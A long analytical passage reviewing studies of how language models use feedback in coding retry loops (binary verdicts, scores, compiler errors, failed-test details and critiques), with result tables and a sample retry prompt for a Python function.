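Reasoning prompts helped the larger models within a retry loop. The table shows the percentage of contest problems each model solved when it could write up to three programs and submit one.

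| Model | Retries without reasoning prompts | Retries with reasoning prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.4 | 40.1 |

In a similar test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 7.0 percent without the prompts and 6.9 percent with them. The figures for reasoning prompts come from the best variant found for each model, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. They also don't show whether asking for reasoning only after a failure is better than asking from the start.

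A narrower request is for a diagnosis, in which the model explains why its program failed before it writes another. There is limited evidence that this helps, mainly from Reflexion's small Rust sample and the slight gains from explanations in Self-Debugging.

Newer models may gain less from either request, because many of them reason before answering without being asked. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to do something similar, using its own successful retry transcripts. In a retry loop, the trained model solved 29.7 percent of the problems without any reasoning prompts, while the original model solved 27.7 percent with them.

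Asking for an explanation also complicates the output format, because the scaffold has to separate the program from the text around it. On its fourth attempt at the bank-account task, for example, Qwen3 Coder Flash commented on the naming mismatch and quoted a function header with no body, which caused an indentation error. A model can also lose attempts to format errors when it doesn't have to explain anything. On Aider's first polyglot leaderboard, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B followed the required format for file edits on only 71.6 percent of the problems, while several other models did so on 100 percent.

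### A template for a small task

The template below is for the second of three attempts at a short Python function. The program from the first attempt never counts the last run of characters, so it returns 1 for "abb" when the answer is 2. The scaffold takes its feedback from visible tests and keeps hidden tests for the final grading. On the first attempt, the scaffold leaves the earlier program and its result out of the prompt.

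The verdict appears in only one place, so an evaluator can remove it or add to it without rewriting anything else. The instruction asks for a program that works on every valid input, which serves as a warning against hard-coding. It is the same in both versions, so it doesn't add a second difference between them. Like most of the wording above, the instruction is untested.

The binary version is:

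```
TASK
Write a Python function longest_run(text) that returns the length of
the longest unbroken run of a single character in the string text.
For an empty string, return 0. Use only the standard library.

ATTEMPT
This is attempt 2 of 3.

YOUR PROGRAM FROM ATTEMPT 1
def longest_run(text):
    best = 0
    run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[i] == text[i - 1]:
            run += 1
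        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best

RESULT OF ATTEMPT 1
Failed.

INSTRUCTION
Write a program that solves the task for every valid input. The final
grading includes tests that do not appear in this message.

OUTPUT FORMAT
Return one complete Python program and no other text.
```

For the test-detail version, the evaluator replaces the result with the following and leaves the rest unchanged:

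```
RESULT OF ATTEMPT 1
Failed.
Call: longest_run("abb")
Expected output: 2
Actual output: 1
```

The evaluator can also ask for a diagnosis by adding "First explain in one sentence why the earlier program failed" to the instruction. The output format then has to allow that sentence, for example as a comment on the first line of the program, so that it doesn't stop the code from running.

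## What the model takes from the score and from its earlier answer

The binary template gives the model its failed program and the word "Failed", neither of which is available in a fresh attempt. Researchers disagree about how much a model uses each. Song and colleagues argue that models search for answers that maximise the score, much as a reinforcement-learning algorithm does. Kwon and colleagues argue that models mostly imitate the earlier answers and make little use of the scores beside them. A more informative score should elicit more of the model's ability if Song and colleagues are right, whereas the scaffold's choice of which earlier answers to keep in the prompt matters more if Kwon and colleagues are.

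### The case that models optimise the score

Song and colleagues show the model only its earlier answers and their scores, but the scores can be detailed enough to show where an attempt went wrong. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 rates each step 0, 1 or 3 according to whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 10 − 4 got a 3, but the next step, 13 − 6, left only 7 and 9 and got a 0.

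Two baselines put written feedback in the prompt instead. Self-Refine solved 47 percent of the puzzles and Reflexion 44 percent, compared with 90 percent for the scored history. The lead was smaller on ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out school science experiments for up to 100 points. The best attempt averaged 88 points with the scored history, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. On competition maths, Qwen3-32B solved 46.7 percent of the AIME problems with the scored history and 43.3 percent with Self-Refine. With the model's reasoning mode on, it solved 80.0 percent with the scored history and 83.3 percent with Self-Refine.

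These comparisons show that a history of scored answers helps, but the benefit could come from the answers alone. To test this, Song and colleagues set every score to 0, and performance dropped. It also dropped when they kept only the three latest attempts. Setting scores to 0 differs from removing them, because it wrongly marks good answers as worthless while the instruction asks for something that scores higher. Their ablations didn't include random or inverted scores.

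Song and colleagues' most interesting test uses a task that the model can't solve from memory. GPT-4.1 mini got the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The score was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the generated one. After 200 rounds the model reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. This suggests that the model used the scores, but the gain could also come from longer abstracts, which tend to match more of the real wording because recall doesn't penalise extra words. A run with random scores would show whether the scores mattered, but Song and colleagues describe none for this task.

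They also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. They gave the model the same five passages of creative writing with randomly assigned scores of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to a passage correlated with its score, whereas chance would produce about 102. Of these heads, 348 attended more to low-scoring passages and 249 to high-scoring ones. The scores therefore affect the model's internal processing, but the analysis doesn't measure whether they change what the model writes.

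### Changing the scores

Kwon and colleagues tested that directly. In their main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 80 coding tasks, 40 from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+ (versions of the two Python benchmarks), and ten attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. On the coding tasks, the prompt showed up to ten earlier programs, drawn at random. The model did clearly better when it saw this history than when it started fresh each time, and the improvement curves were nearly the same whether the scores were true, random or missing. With inverted scores, the curve was slightly lower on the two coding benchmarks but still well above the one for fresh attempts.

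The intervals around these results are fairly wide. The table shows how many percentage points higher the final pass rate was with true scores.

| Benchmark | Compared with | Difference | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | random scores | 2.8 | −4.2 to 9.8 |
| MBPP+ | no scores | 1.4 | −6.4 to 9.1 |
| HumanEval+ | random scores | 0.5 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| HumanEval+ | no scores | 3.7 | −5.6 to 13.0 |

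Kwon and colleagues call the conditions indistinguishable but don't claim that the effect is zero. An evaluator who cares about a five-point effect can't use this experiment to rule one out.

Their best-known figure, 3.9 percent, comes from the experiment with five fixed programs per task. They ran it on six models and 60 tasks, which gave 360 model-task pairs. In 213 pairs, the model did no better with the scored programs than with fresh attempts. In another 133, it did better, but random or inverted scores worked at least as well as true ones. True scores beat fresh attempts and both kinds of false score in only the remaining 14 pairs, or 3.9 percent.

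The experiment can't establish that scores matter as little as the 3.9 percent implies. If scores had no effect and results never tied, true scores would still come out on top by luck in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, but they did so in less than a tenth. This is probably because many pairs tied, and a tie counts as insensitive. A pair ties, for instance, when the model solves the task every time in all conditions, in which case no score could have made a difference. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same classification to the 50-attempt runs, about half of the improvements on MBPP+ counted as sensitive to the score.

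### How often the model copies

The more direct evidence is about copying. Kwon and colleagues put ten of Qwen3.5-9B's own programs for a task in the prompt and measured how much each one's presence raised the probability that the model would write it again. For a program a, the measure is

ΔLOO(a) = log P(a | task, all ten programs) − log P(a | task, the other nine)

LOO stands for "leave one out", P is the probability the model gives program a, and the logarithms are averaged over the program's word fragments. Without scores in the prompt, the value was 0.416 for the lowest-scoring program and 0.162 for the highest-scoring one. Since e^0.416 is about 1.5, seeing the worst program made each of its fragments about 1.5 times as likely on average. The worst program may have gained more because the model was unlikely to write it without seeing it, which left more room for an increase.

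Adding true scores lowered the worst program's value to 0.360, and giving that program a false high score raised it to 0.474, so the model responds to scores in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Seeing the program still matters much more than its score. Kwon and colleagues compare the largest change from the condition without scores, 0.058, with the effect of seeing the program, 0.416, which puts the score's effect at about 14 percent of the program's. The full difference between a true and a false score is 0.114, or 27 percent of the program's effect.

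They also had the model write 500 programs in each condition and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten.

| What the prompt contained besides the task | Share matching one of the ten programs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.3% |
| The ten programs, no scores | 34.3% |
| The programs with true scores | 30.5% |
| The programs, all scored 0 | about 27% |
| The programs with true scores and an instruction not to imitate failures | about 30% |
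| The programs and a written reflection on them | about 18% |
| The reflection only | about 12% |

Showing the programs roughly doubled the share of copies. Scores reduced that share a little, but random scores (about 31 percent) and inverted scores (about 29 percent) reduced it as much as true scores did. The instruction to try "a meaningfully different direction" had almost no effect.

Copying is worse in a retry loop than in this experiment, where some of the ten programs may have been correct and a copy of a correct program would pass. In a loop that stops at the first success, every earlier program has failed, so an exact copy wastes the attempt. The model still copied in more than a quarter of cases when all scores were 0, the condition closest to such a loop.

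A written reflection on what was going wrong reduced copying almost to its natural level, even with the programs still in the prompt. This is a reason to ask for a diagnosis before the next attempt. But Kwon and colleagues don't report pass rates for this condition on the coding tasks, so the drop in copying may not have led to more solved tasks.

A program's position in the history affected copying more than its score did. Moving the best program to the end raised the share of new programs that reproduced it from 3.0 to 13.2 percent (14.9 in a second table). Adding five more copies of it raised the share to 22.8 percent. The same changes had little effect for the worst program, whose share stayed below 4 percent. Retry prompts normally end with the latest failed program, so these figures don't show that the usual order increases copying. They suggest that the model can partly distinguish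 good programs from bad ones even when their scores have little influence.

### Broken programs in the history

Copying earlier programs at random can't explain why the model's performance improved, because its average pass rate would be the same as with fresh attempts. To do better, the model has to recognise the good programs, combine parts of several, or learn something general from them, such as the expected format.

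Kwon and colleagues tested which properties of the programs matter by shuffling their middle lines, interleaving lines from two programs, or inserting a random token that caused a syntax error. The average pass rate on MBPP was 0.245 with ten intact programs from an earlier run in the prompt, and between 0.242 and 0.251 with the damaged ones. It fell to 0.122 with programs for a different task and to 0.102 with random code fragments.

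The test with shuffled lines shows that the history doesn't have to contain working code, but it doesn't show that the content is irrelevant. A program with shuffled lines doesn't run, but it still contains the function name, the formulas and most of the idea, and a programmer could probably repair it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of the programs and not on whether they are correct, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

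The comparison also lacks a condition with no programs, so it cannot show whether programs for another task lowered the score because they misled the model or because they lacked something that relevant programs supply. On ScienceWorld, where the penalty for a failed experiment made the averages negative, histories from a different task scored practically the same as the model's own earlier attempts (−43.0 and −42.2). That is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that task relevance is essential.

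### What a plain failure verdict adds

The scores in these experiments vary from one answer to the next, whereas binary feedback is the same for every failed program. Yen and colleagues measured how much binary feedback improves results on MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Fresh attempts (Pass@5) | Binary feedback (Seq@5) | Difference in points |
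| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | +17.0 |
| MBPP Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | +9.6 |
| MBPP Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | +2.9 |
| MBPP Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | +25.9 |
| HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | +8.3 |
| HumanEval Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | +3.3 |
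| HumanEval Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the gain is large, with 31 more successes in 120 runs on HumanEval Pro. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference is never more than four runs, which could easily be chance.

Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why its code failed. This is plausible and fits the low Pass@5 scores. Sonnet failed nearly two thirds of the HumanEval Pro tasks on all five attempts, which suggests that it kept making the same mistake or misreading the task in the same way. Seeing a failed program in the prompt gives the model a reason to change its reading that a fresh attempt doesn't. This helps only if the model reconsiders the task instead of submitting the same program again, as Qwen3 Coder Flash often did.

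But with binary feedback, the prompt also includes the earlier program and the attempt count, and Yen and colleagues didn't test these separately. Sonnet's gain could come from the verdict, from seeing what it had already tried, or from the two together. The gain therefore doesn't contradict Kwon and colleagues' finding that earlier programs can help without scores.

### Model strength

These results may differ because only strong models make use of a score. Sonnet 4.6, for example, might be able to use information that Qwen3.5-9B can't. Kwon and colleagues tested small open models and mid-range commercial ones, and they list models with more than 100 billion parameters as untested.

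Their own results give this idea little support within the range they covered. Each model attempted 60 tasks in the experiment with fixed programs.

| Model | Tasks improved with scored programs | Of these, sensitive to the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32 | 4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 2 |

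The commercial models benefited from the history on three to four times as many tasks as the two weakest open models, but they were hardly more sensitive to the scores in it. Although ties make the right-hand column a coarse measure, it should show some sign of sensitivity growing with ability if that were happening.

In Yen and colleagues' data, a model's ability to solve the tasks unaided doesn't predict its gain either. Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen had almost the same Pass@5 on HumanEval Pro, but only Sonnet gained much. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest Pass@5 and the second-largest gain. Strong models also don't benefit on every kind of task. On the domain-knowledge tasks of CLBench, binary feedback raised the success rate by an average of only one point across six models. One of the six, Claude Opus 4.7, missed some requirements at first, then fixed 36.9 percent of them when given binary feedback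 and 37.2 percent when given fresh attempts. In Chen and colleagues' translation results from 2023, Codex, the oldest model, gained most from learning that its program was wrong.

All four models in the coding comparison saw the same prompts and tasks, so the large difference between Sonnet and Qwen must come from the models themselves. The data don't show why. The two could differ in general ability, in training on long revision sessions, or only in their tendency to copy.

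### The kind of score

Kwon and colleagues found little effect with graded scores, while Sonnet gained a lot with a plain verdict. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the results depended only on models being able to use a graded score but not a plain verdict.

It becomes more plausible when the score applies to parts of an answer. Song and colleagues scored each step in the Game of 24 and each action in ScienceWorld, so the model could see where an attempt went wrong. Kwon and colleagues gave one pass rate for a whole program and, on ScienceWorld, one total for a whole attempt. On ScienceWorld, the only task both groups used, performance dropped when Song and colleagues set the scores to 0 but hardly changed when Kwon and colleagues removed them. The placement of the scores may explain this difference, but the studies also changed the scores in different ways and used different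 models (GPT-4.1 mini in one, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B in the other). The instructions are a less likely cause, because Kwon and colleagues got the same result with prompts that told the model to explore, to exploit or to reason about the scores.

The model may understand a score better when it comes in words. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers on ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", the model did noticeably worse with inverted scores than with true ones. With numbers, the results had been indistinguishable. On coding tasks, however, the amount of copying stayed about the same when the scores were given in these four words.

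Graded scores helped in a related setting. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) gives a model earlier instructions for a task, sorted from worst to best, with the accuracy each one produced, and asks it to write a better instruction. The model wrote better instructions with the accuracies than with the sorted list alone. This benefit may not carry over to code, because instructions are short and a small change to a good one often produces another good one, while a small change to a program that fails its tests usually leaves it failing.

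### Histories that contain only failures

A more basic difference is that retry histories contain no successes, unlike most of the histories in these experiments. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) showed how much that can matter. The models sorted messages into categories, such as 77 kinds of customer request to a bank, and after each answer were told in words whether it was right. When the history included only correct answers, accuracy rose steeply, and Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 6.2 to 72.2 percent on the banking task. When the history included every answer, mistakes too, the models did not learn effectively.

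Removing or inverting the feedback eliminated nearly all of the gain in Monea and colleagues' task, unlike in Kwon and colleagues'. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In Monea and colleagues' task, every message in the history is different, so a correct answer serves as a worked example for similar messages, and the feedback identifies it as correct. In Kwon and colleagues' task, the model works on the same problem each time and can judge an earlier program by reading it.

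Neither study shows how to improve a retry loop by filtering. The loop ends at the first success, so a scaffold that kept only successes would have no history to show the model, and every attempt would start fresh. Kwon and colleagues found that showing the highest-scoring programs worked better than showing the lowest-scoring ones. A scaffold could do the same if the verifier gives partial credit. The benefit would then come from how the scaffold uses the scores, whether or not the model uses them.

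Seeing a failed answer can also make a model's next answer worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same problems with and without an incorrect draft solution, and asked them to check the draft before answering. With the draft, most open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition maths. On CRUXEval-I, where the model has to find an input that makes a short function return a given output, Nemotron-32B fell from 77.1 to 53.7 percent and GPT-OSS-120B from 89.2 to 81.0. On most benchmarks, warning the models that the draft was wrong didn't prevent the loss. In the Game of 24, answers written after seeing the incorrect draft were closer to it in structure than answers written without it. Kwon and colleagues measured the same tendency to stay close to earlier answers in code.

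The strongest commercial models lost much less. GPT-5 dropped by about six points on two of four maths competitions and hardly changed on the other two, and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than four points with a single draft. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, and Cheng and colleagues tested these models only on maths. Still, the pattern fits Yen and colleagues' results, where retrying with a failed program visible helped Sonnet but made no difference for Qwen. When a draft strongly influences a model, that influence may cancel out whatever the model learns from the verdict.

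In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on the Game of 24, a single incorrect draft reduced Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on one answer from 78.5 to 43.4 percent. GPT-4.1 solved 90 percent of the puzzles in Song and colleagues' experiment with up to 49 earlier attempts in its prompt, but a puzzle counted as solved if any of 50 answers was right. The prompt also included scores for each step and, in many rounds, an instruction to try something completely different. Any of these differences, or the choice of model, could account for the gap between the two results.

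Together, these studies show that a history of failures can help one model and not another under the same protocol, but they don't show whether the verdict itself contributes anything. Testing that would require retrying a strong model on tasks it has just failed, under two further conditions. One prompt would include the verdict but not the failed program. The other would include the program as a draft to improve, without mentioning the tests. Either would need only small changes to Yen and colleagues' prompt, but nobody seems to have published the comparison for a model like Sonnet 4.6.

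## What error messages and critiques add, and how revisions fail

A model that receives only a verdict has to find its own mistake. Most retry loops give it more help, such as a compiler's error message, details of failed tests or a written critique from a critic that may or may not know the grading criteria. Scores generally rise as the feedback gets more specific, but models often fail to act on it.

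### Compiler errors

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Its error message usually gives the line and the type of mistake, but doesn't show whether the program would produce the right answers.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on ABAP, the language companies use to adapt SAP's business software. Little ABAP code is public, so models have had few examples to learn from. The benchmark has 164 HumanEval problems adapted to ABAP and 16 tasks involving SAP database tables. Eight models attempted each of the 180 tasks ten times, with up to five rounds of feedback after the first program. The SAP system creates a class to hold the program, checks the syntax and then runs unit tests. It stops at the first stage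 that fails, and the model receives the error message from that stage.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model had solved the task.

| Model | First program | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4 | 13.6 | 26.3 | 46.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 12.9 | 20.1 | 29.3 |
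| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 13.0 |

The eighth model, Codestral 22B, never solved a task, because it mixed explanations into its code and the scaffold couldn't reliably separate the two. The feedback also included unit-test results, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of compiler messages. But for the seven models in the table, syntax errors made up 82 to 95 percent of failures, so most of their feedback came from the compiler.

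Wallraven and colleagues ran no control with fresh attempts, but the first-attempt scores limit what such a control could have shown. If a model's average success rate is p, K fresh attempts would be expected to solve at most 1 − (1 − p)^K of the tasks, because differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower the result. Six fresh attempts by GPT-OSS-120B could have solved at most 8.3 percent of the tasks, while it reached 46.2 percent with feedback. Llama 3.3 70B failed in all 1,800 of its first attempts but succeeded in a fifth of the runs after five rounds of feedback. For GPT-5, the limit for three fresh attempts is 47.4 percent, 11 points below its score after two rounds of feedback. Qwen3-Coder gained only nine points in five rounds, which extra attempts alone could explain.

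All eight models failed 20 tasks in every run, whatever the feedback. All 20 came from HumanEval, and 19 involved lists or arrays. GPT-4 could already solve most of HumanEval in Python in 2023, so the algorithms are unlikely to be the obstacle. The tests may require a data type that the task doesn't specify, much as the bank-account task omitted the function name, but Wallraven and colleagues leave the cause open.

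In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) found a much smaller effect in more common languages. They gave six older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,651 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. When a program failed, they gave the model up to two rounds of feedback, depending on the type of failure. If the program crashed or didn't compile, the model got the error message. If the program was too slow, they told the model it had timed out. If it ran but gave wrong answers, they told the model only that the program had failed the tests and should print nothing except the output.

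Feedback raised Pass@1 by an average of five percentage points. Most of this came from a four-point drop in compilation errors, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. The effect was largest in Rust, whose compiler is strict and gives detailed messages. Compilation errors there fell by eight points, but wrong answers rose by three, presumably because some of the repaired programs compiled but failed the tests.

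Even this small gain may not be due to the feedback. Nogueira and colleagues compared a single program with a feedback run that could contain three. Without feedback, going from one attempt to five typically raised the score by up to 10 or 12 points, so two extra attempts could plausibly have added about five points.

The two studies differ in how many failures a compiler could catch. In the ABAP study, the compiler rejected most failed programs. In PROBE, GPT-4.1 mini's programs failed to compile only 2 to 7 percent of the time in the four compiled languages, but gave wrong answers in more than a fifth of the tests. A compiler message helps when the model's solution is workable but incorrectly expressed in the language, and does little when the solution is based on a misreading of the problem.

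### Failed tests

Details of a failed test can reveal mistakes that a compiler misses. Yen and colleagues compared these details with binary feedback on the same coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Binary feedback | Test details | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 97.8 | +35.6 |
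| MBPP Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48.1 | 67.4 | +19.3 |
| MBPP Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.5 | 77.0 | +18.5 |
| MBPP Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.7 | 98.5 | +17.8 |
| HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 89.2 | +55.9 |
| HumanEval Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7 | 97.5 | +35.8 |
| HumanEval Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 | +20.0 |
| HumanEval Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 45.8 | +13.3 |

Test details helped every model, including DeepSeek and Qwen, which had gained almost nothing from binary feedback. Gemini benefited most. On HumanEval Pro, it went from solving a third of the tasks to nearly matching Sonnet, so it could evidently fix its programs when the feedback showed what was wrong with them. Part of the gain may instead come from the expected outputs included in the details, since the same tests decide the final grade.

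Aider also shows the model its test errors, and its leaderboard lists the scores before and after that feedback. The results below are from April 2025, so these models are no longer current. The last column applies the limit from the ABAP study to two fresh attempts.

| Model | After first attempt | After second attempt | Limit for two fresh attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (high) | 36.9 | 79.6 | 60.2 |
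| o4-mini (high) | 19.6 | 72.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0 | 52.4 | 36.0 |

The leaderboard doesn't include a blind retry, a second attempt without any information about the first, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from the test errors and how much from having another try. The limit implies that at least 19 points of o3's increase and 37 of o4-mini's come from something in the second prompt, though chance variation in a single run of 225 exercises could account for some of those points. That prompt contains the test errors, the earlier program and the instruction to trust the tests, so the errors may not be the only cause.

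o4-mini solved a fifth of the exercises on its first attempt, then repaired 118 of its 181 failures, or 65 percent, in one retry. The errors probably supplied some detail that the first prompt lacked or that the model had overlooked, since a list of errors would hardly have helped so much if the exercises had been beyond the model's ability.

### Critiques with and without the criteria

Whether a written critique helps seems to depend mostly on whether the critic knows what the grader is looking for.

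Yen and colleagues tested this outside coding, on the domain-knowledge tasks of CLBench. For each task, they noted which of the grader's criteria the first answer failed, picked the later answer that met the most criteria, and calculated the share of the original failures it had fixed, which they call criterion repair. The table combines results from five models on 30 tasks each.

| Condition | What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
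| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | no earlier answer or feedback | 36.5% |
| Binary feedback | earlier answers and a failure verdict | 34.4% |
| Uninformed critic | a critique written without the criteria | 36.8% |
| Informed critic | a critique written with the criteria | 73.8% |

Binary feedback and the uninformed critic did no better than fresh attempts, while the informed critic doubled the repair rate. The uninformed critic's average combines very different results across models. With that critic's feedback, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 30.8 to 42.0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 37.2 to 26.0 percent. The informed critic brought all five models to between 69.8 and 77.1 percent.

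The style of the critique also changed for two models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which got questions from the uninformed critic and direct instructions from the informed one. The other three models got questions from both critics and still improved by 28 to 42 points when the critic knew the criteria, so style can't explain the result.

Some criteria are hard to guess. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women and receives a request from a player on a men's netball team. To pass, it has to refuse and say that the reason is the user's gender. An uninformed critic could easily accept a polite refusal on other grounds. In such cases the informed critic mainly passes on the grader's requirements, and the score measures how well the model follows them.

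In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) built a coding experiment around this kind of missing information. They gave ten models a one-sentence summary of each problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user. They gave it the full problem and a correct solution, and instructed it to help without giving the solution away. Each coding model had up to five attempts and received only its latest program and the feedback on it.

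The user's feedback was a sentence, a paragraph, suggested changes to the code, or a rewritten summary. For comparison, the models also critiqued their own programs using only the summary, and made a single attempt at the full problem. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
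| Summary and self-critique | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Summary and rewritten summaries | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |
| Summary and one-sentence feedback | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Summary and paragraph feedback | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Summary and suggested code changes | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |

Self-critique can't recover facts that the model never had, which is why it did so badly on APPS. Feedback from a user who had seen the solution restored most of what the summary had removed, and usually worked best as a paragraph or suggested code. On APPS and ClassEval, the model did better with suggested code than with the full problem. But the conversations allowed up to five attempts instead of one, and the user knew the solution, so this doesn't show that conversation is better than a complete description.

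Informed critiques also work on larger projects. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 129 tasks, including the user's starting files, from real sessions between users and coding agents. They ran ten models in Claude Code, OpenHands or both, for 19 combinations of model and scaffold. A judge model scored each result on eleven aspects of quality, such as whether the code runs, how robust it is and how usable the interface is. Other AI agents turned the judge's scores and reasons into repair instructions, which the original model used to revise its work once.

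The revision raised the score by an average of 10.05 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved most, from 76.9 to 96.1 in Claude Code. Claude Fable 5, which had the best first versions in both scaffolds, gained 5 to 7 points.

Shi and colleagues also ran a control that most such studies lack: an unguided second round in which each model started from the same first version and received the original request again, word for word. This raised scores by 1.9 to 7.0 points, or 4.3 on average, so a second attempt without guidance accounts for about two fifths of the average gain from guided revision. Guided revision outscored the control in all 19 combinations, by 3.0 to 13.5 points.

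A critique can improve the way a model works. In one case, GLM-5.2 had to add a login service to an existing application. In the first round, it found that the build tools were missing, looked for them and stopped without compiling anything. The critique named the faulty files and required a service that builds and answers login requests. In the second round, the model installed the tools, compiled, fixed the errors the compiler reported, compiled again and tested a login. To meet the critique's requirement, the model had to collect much more detailed feedback for itself.

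The gains depend on a fallible judge, whose agreement with individual human annotators averaged 0.14 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.34 between the humans. The judge matched human reliability only on the coarser question of whether the work was usable. The judge's reasons also shaped the repair instructions, so part of the guided gain may come from meeting this judge's preferences, an advantage the unguided round did not have.

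### Repeated, ignored and broken

Specific feedback helps only if the model acts on it, and the most obvious failure is submitting the same program again. Yen and colleagues found that 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions on the two coding benchmarks were identical to the previous program. The figure was 6 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that did best when given test details. At Qwen's rate, a full run of five attempts contains about three different programs.

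Even this count may understate the problem, because it compares only consecutive programs. On the bank-account task, Qwen's second and third programs repeated its first. Its fourth was different, and its fifth repeated the first again, which would count as a real revision because it differed from the fourth. A scaffold could catch such repeats by comparing each new program with all the earlier ones and requesting another if it finds a match.

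Other revisions change something but not what the feedback asked for. Yen and colleagues read 14 examples closely, wrote annotation instructions based on them, and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 more revisions from the two coding benchmarks, AdvancedIF and CLBench. Of these revisions, 22 percent met none of the valid requests in the feedback, 34 percent met some at least partly, and 44 percent met all of them.

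The annotator didn't see which model had written a revision or whether it had passed. Claude Sonnet independently classified a sample of the revisions and agreed with the annotator on 80 percent of them, though less often on CLBench. No human checked the labels in bulk. The 22 percent figure also includes tasks other than coding, so it is only a rough guide to how often models ignore test results.

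In one example, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline off-topic questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answered, and was told in the feedback that it should have declined. In its revisions, it kept its answer and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. It failed the same criterion on all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth. On the strength-coach task, DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded its refusal each time but never gave the user's gender as the reason, although this point was in the feedback.

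Pan and colleagues measured how much feedback changed a program's text and which tests it passed. Weaker models such as Gemma 7B often rewrote a lot of text with little effect on the test results. Stronger models could change the results considerably with fairly small edits. Pan and colleagues conclude that when results after feedback are poor, it is more often because models use the feedback badly than because they ignore it.

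They also checked whether the simulated user was right about the program being correct or incorrect. Oddly, when the feedback included suggested code changes, the stronger models were more likely to make the program worse if the user was right than if the user was wrong. This may be because the loop stopped at a correct program, so a mistaken user had usually told the model that a faulty program was fine. The model then had little reason to change the program, and so little opportunity to make it worse.

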